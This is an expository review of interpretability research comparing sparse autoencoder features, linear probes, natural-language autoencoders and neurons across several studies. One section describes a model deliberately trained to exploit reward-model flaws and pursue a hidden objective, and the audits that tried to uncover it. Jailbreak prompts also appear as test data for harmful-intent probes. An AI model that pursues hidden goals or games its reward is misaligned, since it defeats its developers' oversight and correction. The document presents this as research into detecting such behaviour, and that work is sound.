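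This is good evidence that the features' effects survive the rest of the model's computation, but the comparison favors the chosen features. The researchers matched the lengths of the two directions but did not match how strongly the features were active. They tested each chosen feature where it was most active in the text, while the feature it was compared with only had to be active there. They also measured the effect on the token that the chosen feature should promote.

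More importantly here, the partners were learned features too. A random direction would probably fail the token test, since it would promote a list of unrelated tokens. It is less clear that it would fail the attention test. In Gemma, the number of specialists rises and falls from layer to layer as the model alternates between two kinds of attention. Liu and Deng take this as a sign that features inherit the model's structure. But they compute the numbers from the next layer's attention weights, so random directions might show the same pattern.

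### What an equal score implies

Suppose that half the features in a dictionary reflect something the network learned, and that 90% of these score well on a test. If 30% of the other features also score well, then 75% of the high scorers reflect learning. If 90% of the others score well, the share is 50%, the same as in the dictionary as a whole. So when a random control scores as well as the trained network or dictionary, a high score is not evidence for or against a feature.

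The controls therefore weaken any estimate of how many meaningful features a dictionary contains if the estimate is based only on automated scores, which are currently the only way to check millions of features. They hardly affect the evidence for the Arabic script feature or the Kobe Bryant example, where researchers also changed individual features and found that the effects on the model's output matched the labels.

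The random networks also don't show that autoencoders invent structure. A random transformer still carries information about which token it received, and a feature for "trainers" reads that information correctly. Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoder's features may faithfully reflect a simple computation. A unit can therefore be readable even if the network didn't have to learn anything for it to exist. A single-token feature counts only trivially against the claim that all units are opaque, because it reveals nothing that one couldn't learn from the input.

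If many dictionaries, including random ones, give readable features for the same trained network, it is harder to argue either that no readable units can be recovered or that one particular dictionary contains the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues' results therefore mostly support the doubts raised by different seeds and dictionary sizes, and offer little support for the claim that neural networks are opaque.

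### A better control

The automated tests are easy partly because they compare passages that activate a feature with random passages. A description such as "sports coaches" would do fairly well for the "trainers" feature, since random passages rarely contain the word "trainers". A harder test would use only passages that contain the token and measure how well the description can be used to predict which ones activate the feature. Researchers could separately count features that respond to the token in every context, since these would leave nothing to predict. The remaining features would have to depend on context, which a random network can presumably use only in crude ways.

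A fair test of what features do would compare removing a learned feature with removing a random direction, both at the same strength and at a level that occurs in ordinary text. The researchers would use the feature's description to choose which behaviour to measure before looking at the feature's effects. They would also report the score for an edit that does nothing, which would have exposed the weakness of the editing test on Llama.

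Random dictionaries also need careful matching. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a learned dictionary of 131,072 features with a random one of the same size, under a rule fixed in advance for how many of 16 comparisons the learned one had to win. The two had nearly the same average number of active features, about 125, but the random dictionary's median was 50, and 11% of its features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. This uneven activity could make the random dictionary lose regardless of what the other one had learned.

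Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of autoencoder train all three frozen versions on the same data, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. Liu and Deng's tests would be worth adding because they require only the weights, so running them on a trained frozen dictionary would take little extra work.

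## Sparse features against simple probes on practical tasks

Random networks and partly random dictionaries score well on the automated readability tests, but practical tasks are harder to pass by accident. Two such tasks are recognizing a concept in a text and changing what the model writes. Older tools that need less compute already do both, so sparse features can be judged by whether they do better.

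### Reading a concept with and without an autoencoder

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each coordinate of the activation vector. From an activation x it calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The researcher collects labelled examples, such as 500 prompts about dogs and 500 about other things. Training then adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. The result w is a direction in activation space, as a feature's is, but it comes from labels and not from an attempt to rebuild the activations.

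To train a sparse probe, the researcher passes each activation through the encoder, keeps the k features whose average strength differs most between examples with and without the concept, and fits a classifier to those k numbers. Researchers usually measure both kinds of probe by AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

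A linear probe on the original activations has more information than a probe on the autoencoder's features. In the earlier example of an autoencoder with no feature for the third coordinate, the activation (2, 1, 3) became (2, 1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) gives 3 on the original and 0 on the reconstruction. No probe on the features can recover the 3, because the features would be the same whatever the third coordinate was. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss of information as a reason to expect sparse probes to do worse.

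The argument is inconclusive because a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation either. Suppose a concept is present when some coordinate is 1 or −1, and absent when it is 0. No single weight and threshold on that coordinate can separate presence from absence. An autoencoder could have one feature for each sign, and the sum of their strengths would be 1 exactly when the concept is present.

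Sparse probes might also do better when labels are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates, so with 20 examples infinitely many choices of w fit the labels perfectly. Many of them rely on coincidences in those 20 texts. A probe on 16 features has only 17 numbers to fit. If one of the features already represents the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it.

### One hundred and thirteen datasets

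In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks. These ranged from simple ones, such as judging whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They read activations at the last token of each prompt, mostly in Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

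Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the linear probe above) and a small neural network. A researcher who tries many probes and reports the best test score will overstate how good that probe is, because some will do well by luck. To avoid this, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on a separate test set. They tested whether adding sparse probes to the options improved that score.

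With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have been slightly lower as a result. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What they changed | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | The full set of methods with and without sparse probes |
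| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples contain the concept | The same |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Logistic regression and one sparse probe |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets with, for example, another language or altered names | Logistic regression and one sparse probe |

Sparse probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of the first three difficulties, and they often did worse than logistic regression on the shifted data. Under the first two difficulties, the practitioner sometimes chose sparse probes, for up to 40 datasets, so the selection rule did not exclude them.

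One failure on shifted data occurred because a feature mostly followed an English phrase, although its description suggested a concept. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence, and the dictionary had a feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms. By itself, this feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, by contrast, was active on Greek and Chinese sentences. Features therefore differ in whether they respond across languages, and a short description doesn't show whether a given feature does.

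Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse probes on one biology-related dataset. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the baselines were still limited to the last token. A fairer rival learns two vectors, q and v, and calculates

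score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

The weights aₜ determine how much each token counts, and v is used to detect the concept in each token. When this probe was included among the baselines, sparse probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The researchers also tried eight types of autoencoder released between 2023 and 2024. Probing improved slightly with the newer types, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness. They acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true units, if someone had them, might give only a small advantage over a linear probe.

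### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had trained the public autoencoders that many of these studies use, so it had good reason to want them to work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on a safety-relevant task, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful.

They trained probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions, then tested them on requests from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (additions meant to make a model comply) that were not in the training data. Others contained a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as listing synonyms for the request's key words. A probe that responded only to dangerous words would wrongly classify these as harmful.

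Linear probes did better than sparse probes on new prompts. The team had expected linear probes to do better only on familiar prompts, since relying on a handful of meaningful features should leave sparse probes less room for accidental patterns. A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. Single features couldn't fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they were distinctly worse on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

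To see whether the autoencoder had discarded something, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions. The table gives the loss in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations:

| | Training prompts | Other familiar prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public autoencoder | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe scores about the same on the reconstruction as on the original activation when prompts are familiar, but about five percentage points lower when they are new. A poor choice of features can't explain this loss, because the probe can use the whole reconstruction. The part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild therefore helped the probe recognize harmful intent in unfamiliar forms.

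The reconstruction accounts for only part of the failure, and the team could not explain the rest. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The features may also represent the right concepts badly, for instance because specific features have absorbed part of a general one. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones.

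Features did help the team clean its data. An early sparse probe relied on a feature for question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop. They could also find this without an autoencoder, by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and reading the tokens it scored highest.

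Sparse features showed a more interesting advantage on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single feature agreed with the vote more often than a sparse probe with 128 features did, and much more often than logistic regression. Wrong labels can mislead a probe trained on them, but they can't change what an existing feature detects. However, logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences, and the methods were about equally accurate over the whole set.

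Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They cited their own results and negative results from others, and said that no single failure would have been enough to justify the decision. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the method, but they kept it as a tool for investigating puzzling behavior. They said they might return to the research if the method's main problems became easier to solve. This is best read as the team's position in March 2025. The post was still on the team's list, *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, in June 2026, but that doesn't show whether the team's view had changed.

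### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on both detecting a concept in text and getting a model to produce it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to stand for it. A language model wrote examples with and without each concept. The detection test also included misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense.

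To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing its activations towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any one of them makes the overall score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
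|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Feature whose description named the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two rows for features differ only in how the researchers chose the feature. When they used the labelled examples to pick the best one, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the linear probe's score. Most of the failure therefore came from bad descriptions, and a good detector was usually elsewhere in the dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tended to miss abstract concepts. Bad descriptions are a problem for anyone who wants to look concepts up by name, but much less of a problem for the claim that the dictionary contains readable units.

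The word-count method did almost as well as the linear probe, even though it uses only the text and no information from the network. Evidently, many of the concepts could be detected from the vocabulary of the examples. This limits what we can conclude from any of the detection scores.

The table also contains a surprise about probes. A linear probe was one of the best ways to detect a concept and one of the worst ways to produce it. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

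x = (c + n, n)

where c is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise. The weights (1, −1) are ideal for detection, because (c + n) − n = c. But adding more of the concept to the activation changes only the first coordinate, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also disturbs the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between average activations, with and without the concept, is (1, 0) when the noise averages out, and that method did steer better than the probe. Features also did better than probes at steering, although all three were far behind prompting.

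In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial reply, *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. After removing rare tags and any features with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features was about as good on several forums as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had averaged 0.615 in AxBench, but prompting was still better.

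Part of the improvement may come from simpler labels, since prompting improved as well, but the selection of features matters more. AxBench started with a concept and tested whether its feature could produce it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started with the pairs of features and tags that matched best. Their result shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest, even without screening for effects on the output, but not that someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept will find a feature for it.

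### An encoder that ignores length

Some of the losses may also come from a correctable flaw in how autoencoders detect features. The standard encoder takes a dot product, which is

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the feature's direction and the activation. A long activation vector therefore gives a high score even if it points mostly elsewhere. The next block of a modern transformer typically rescales its input to a standard length, so it largely ignores the length that the encoder is measuring.

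Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed the score to

s = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos θ + constant

and let training choose a and b. With a = 1 this is the ordinary dot product up to a scale factor, and with a = 0 length doesn't matter at all. Take one token with length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 to some feature, and another with length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. With a = 1 and b = 0, the scores before the constant are 3 and 1.8, so the poorly aligned token wins. With a = 0.26, close to the value that training chose, they are about 0.55 and 1.08. This matters most for BatchTopK autoencoders, where tokens compete with one another for active features.

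On one layer of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 features, the standard and new encoders both explained 77% of the variance. The accuracy of the best single feature, averaged over eight classification datasets, rose from 0.667 with the standard encoder to 0.808 with the new one, or to 0.813 when each feature had its own value of a. The largest gains were in recognizing languages and computer code, but the average gain was still about nine percentage points without those tasks. The standard encoder did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points.

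This is a large gain for a small change, and some earlier failures may be due more to a poor encoder than to a lack of suitable directions in the model. But the main comparison is between autoencoders, so it doesn't show that the new features can match a linear probe. The new dictionary had better features for the concepts on the researchers' list, but its features weren't more readable in general. In an automated readability test of 1,000 features from each dictionary, about a fifth passed with either encoder.

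### What a winning probe implies for opacity

These defeats are evidence against the claim that all units are opaque. When a linear probe detects harmful intent almost perfectly in prompts unlike its training data, people can read harmful intent along some direction in the activations. If the autoencoder has no good feature for it, the dictionary is incomplete or badly arranged, but the network is more readable than we would conclude from the dictionary alone. The case for opacity would have been stronger if both methods had failed.

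The evidence from probes also has limits. Many concepts are easy to read from the words of a prompt, as the word counts in AxBench show, and probes on a network with random weights might pass some of the same tests. Harmful intent is a better example because the test included dangerous words in harmless tasks. Even there, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may combine many concepts instead of finding one that the model represents. Such a combination would have a clear meaning for people but would not be a unit in the model's computation.

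A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, since that information could be present without affecting the output. Steering can test this. Probe directions steered poorly in AxBench, but the example with noise shows that a poor steering direction doesn't prove the concept is unused.

Finally, a set of 113 probes provides 113 readable directions, but it doesn't rebuild the activation or account for the rest of what the model represents. It therefore can't meet the condition of coverage, which a dictionary at least attempts to meet. Training a probe also requires someone to first think of the concept and collect labelled examples.

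### Concepts that nobody had labelled

Peng, Movva and colleagues use this difference to reconcile the positive and negative results. Autoencoders lost on tasks where researchers supplied the concept at the start, and did well on tasks where researchers were trying to find the concept. For example, a researcher studying what makes people click on a headline may be familiar with the idea of surprise but not know beforehand that it is the one to test.

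Rajiv Movva and colleagues had developed a method for such questions earlier in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the vector for each document into a list of feature strengths.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks.
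3. A language model compares documents that strongly activate a selected feature with documents that don't activate it, and describes the difference in words.

Peng, Movva and colleagues give as examples a feature in news headlines that responds to protests and dissent, and one in US Congress speeches that responds to criticism of Congress for doing nothing. A linear probe could predict clicks from the same vectors, perhaps more accurately, but it would produce a single unnamed direction. Someone could read the texts that score highest on it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their probes. But if clicks depend on surprise, conflict and cats, those texts would mix all three, whereas separate features could reveal each one. Social scientists have begun to use sparse features in this way, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines them with formal statistical tests.

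The distinction is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from less demanding tests than the evidence against autoencoders on known concepts. Movva was a lead author of both the method and the argument for it. Discovery also has no fixed list of right answers, so it is harder to compare autoencoders fairly with other tools. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for unknown flaws in datasets, ordinary probes found the same flaws as autoencoders once the researchers knew how to use the probes.

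Most of these discoveries are also about texts rather than the network that processed them. Researchers can learn something about readers from a feature that predicts clicks. The feature is also some evidence that the network arranges its activations in a readable way, but it doesn't explain anything the network does. The work by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more relevant to opacity. When the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it", they found that features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Researchers could have used a probe to test for "rabbit", but only if they had already suspected that the model plans its rhymes.

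### The audit of a hidden objective

Safety researchers most want to discover unknown concepts when a model has a goal its developers don't know about. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about.

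Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data.

The teams couldn't have started this investigation with a linear probe, because they had no labelled cases of the model pursuing the objective. That makes the audit better evidence that features are useful than another classification test would be. But the successful teams had several tools and access to the training data, so we can't credit the autoencoder alone for their success. In follow-up work, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was also a good alternative. And the researchers had planted the objective through documents about it, which probably left clearer traces than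 a goal that arose by accident would.

### Explanations in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that may compete with sparse autoencoders at discovery itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. Their method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

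1. The first receives one activation vector h and writes a description z of it.
2. The second receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and teaches the second to rebuild the original more accurately.

At first the copies produced nonsense, because a language model isn't trained to read its own internal vectors. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text that had led to each activation. After this stage the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance, rising to 60% to 80% by the end of training.

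The method needs no labels for particular concepts, as with a sparse autoencoder, but it also has no fixed dictionary of features. Its descriptions can therefore combine ideas freely, and nobody has to work out what a feature means from its examples. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in other languages.

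They also repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. In the description of the activation at the end of the first line, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house".

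The descriptions are easy to read, but they can contain false statements. A description of an activation from a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when such details are wrong, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out false statements, because it tests the description as a whole and not each sentence. A sparse feature can also have a wrong label, but its activation is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat and test against a new label.

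The researchers tested the method by having AI agents investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Agents with these descriptions found the cause of the model's behavior more often than the baselines did, and could do so without the training data that the earlier audit had relied on. According to a summary on the website Noqta, they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for the baselines. The lower figure covers a group of methods, not sparse autoencoders in particular. Even the better agents missed the objective in at least 85% of attempts, on a model whose makers knew it had one.

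## Neurons examined again in 2026

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were hard to interpret. This view was still common in January 2026, when *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) described polysemanticity, in which one neuron has several meanings, as widespread in language models and presented a team of AI agents to explain such neurons. By the end of November, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic had argued that people can interpret most neurons after all. If they are right, sparse features are still interpretable, but the problem they were meant to solve was smaller than researchers thought.

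### The cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes

The best-known of these arguments is Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view by co-writing "Zoom In", which made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron famous, and by starting the OpenAI project that surveyed GPT-2 XL. He now argues that he and others misread the main evidence for polysemantic neurons, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

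Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times. When he asked what single thing they might have in common, he decided it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

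The dobermann and the snail are the most useful examples, because they could have counted against the new description. But when Olah and colleagues looked for a shared shape in 2020, the images they generated included whiskers and fur, which would not be needed to activate a pure V detector. A better test would be to show the network a plain drawing of a V and a cat's face with its outline rounded off. If Cammarata is right, the drawing should activate the neuron strongly and the altered cat should not. He also based his description on the images that activated the neuron most, and in 2013 that method had made random directions look meaningful too.

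The case rests on more than one neuron. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects. To his knowledge, nobody had noticed them before.

Cammarata also withdraws the example that introduced superposition in "Zoom In", a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons. He and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing that information there for later neurons to extract. Cammarata now says that no later neuron extracts it, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

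Even if an image model's neurons are readable, they are not necessarily the best units for explaining it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on InceptionV1's early layers. The network has neurons that detect curves at various angles but miss some angles in between, and the autoencoders produced features that fill those gaps. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a peer-reviewed study of AlexNet, reports that principal components explain the network more completely than neurons do and are easier to interpret.

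### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron learns one thing during training and then extends to related things, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think it combined two unrelated things.

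The two explanations differ in how much one meaning of a neuron reveals about the others. Under superposition, a network puts concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing that a neuron responds to Arabic script gives no clue that it also responds to DNA. Under recursive generalization, a chain of links connects the neuron's meanings, although the two ends may have little in common.

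Cammarata tested the idea by training image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he added later architectural improvements but kept the model size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broad neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars.

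This is a reasonable test because superposition seems to predict a different result. If a network packs unrelated concepts together when it runs out of neurons, a smaller network should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. In the main experiment of Elhage and colleagues, a network with too little room did this, but their artificial concepts occurred independently, so they shared nothing like "car" that a broader neuron could represent. Concepts in real images do share such things, and Cammarata's networks apparently developed broader neurons to represent them.

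Cammarata's explanation is harder to apply to the one-layer language model that Bricken and colleagues studied. It is hard to imagine a chain that links the citations, HTTP requests and Korean text that activate one of its neurons. The model also relies on a direction for Arabic script that is spread over many neurons, none of them specific to the script. Cammarata attributes the mess in early models to ordinary, mostly fixable problems. That may also be true of this model, but a retrained image model can't establish it.

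His more general point, which doesn't depend on how the mixtures arise, is that calling a neuron polysemantic often means nobody has found a good explanation yet. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which would look like a jumble to a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics. In a large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

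### What the 90% counts

Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. About 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in GPT-2 XL hardly have a negative side, because their non-linear function never goes below about −0.17. Most recent language models use a different kind of neuron, called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of its input x:

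a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^−t)

The first factor works as a gate. If g·x is 4, the gate is about 3.93, and the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the gate is only −0.07, so the activation stays close to zero for any u·x between −2 and 2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by the activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations therefore change the residual stream in opposite directions, and they may occur on quite different texts.

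Describing a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes sense, but it gives a percentage of poles, not of neurons. Suppose the audit covers both poles of every neuron, and each pole has an independent 90% chance of having one job. Then 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and many of those would still have two jobs in total, one per pole.

The essay compares the 90% with 1.7%, the share of GPT-2 XL's neurons that the 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The model, the unit and the standard all changed. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, which provides a third figure that helps separate the effects of these changes.

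| | 2023 survey | 2026, old model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| What counts | An automatic explanation passes a threshold | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% of a random 500 | About 90% |

With 500 neurons, the sampling margin of error is only about four percentage points. The first two columns cover the same model and unit, yet the share rises by 68 points, so most of the increase comes from better tools, a looser standard or both. In 2023 an explanation had to predict how strongly the neuron was active on each token. A rater can judge that a neuron has one main meaning while ignoring tokens that don't fit, if they look minor.

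The 2023 figure of 1.7% also depends on the threshold. It amounts to about 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, three times as many as the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored 0.8 or more.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on his choices. It changes with the depth of the layer, with what counts as one thing, and above all with how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools produced some apparent exceptions. The *Titanic* neuron often activates where the next word will be "boat", but a program that looked only at earlier text had classed these cases as unrelated. In the sets he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures,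 but these samples were small. He says he included a single number mainly because early readers wanted one.

### Neurons in circuits at Transluce

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In 2024 it published automatically generated descriptions of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In November 2025, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, compared neurons with sparse features as parts of circuits, the chains of units through which a model reaches a particular answer. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026, so it is one of the few peer-reviewed works on this side of the argument.

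Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly in the neurons. Because the neurons of an MLP block account for all of its output, these circuits do not need the error nodes that blocked some traces in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But people can't necessarily understand a circuit just because it has few neurons. Someone who knows which 50 neurons produced an answer still has to work out what each one contributes.

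### Deleting the weak activations

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

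The researchers kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer on each token and set the others to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

If weak activations matter this little, a description of a neuron can leave them out. The measured effect on the model's predictions supports Templeton and colleagues' earlier reply that weak feature activations probably don't mean much. Tigges and colleagues add that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile on the positive side or below the 3rd on the negative.

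Tigges and colleagues call the damage modest. A 2.9% rise would take a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06 and raise the perplexity by about 6%. If the loss follows a simple power law and a tenfold cut in training compute raises it by 11%, a 2.9% rise is like losing almost half the training compute. They altered every layer, yet the damage was far smaller than in GPT-4, which predicted only as well as a model with a tenth of its compute after OpenAI rebuilt a single layer from features.

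The comparison is uneven, though, because the experiment left the surviving activations unchanged, while an autoencoder has to rebuild the whole vector from its own directions. The experiment also measures how many neurons the model needs on a token, not whether anyone can interpret them.

### Computational roles and tests of the descriptions

To study readability, Tigges and colleagues looked at what neurons do before asking which texts activate them. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the occasions on which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with much larger effects than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

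This method is better than human judgment for deciding whether two uses of a neuron belong together. If the same earlier neurons drive the activation in both cases and the same later ones respond, the network processes the cases alike, even if they look unrelated to a person. But any grouping needs a similarity threshold, and a looser threshold yields fewer modes. The researchers also compared neurons with random directions, which is the right control because neurons are special only if random directions split into clearly more modes, or less readable ones, under the same threshold.

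AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron in ordinary language, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

1. **Detection.** A language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time against random text.
2. **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers deleted the real neuron, put the predicted values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It repaired 73% of what was repairable.
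3. **Synthesis.** Agents used the description to write new text, and got the neurons to activate more strongly than on anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

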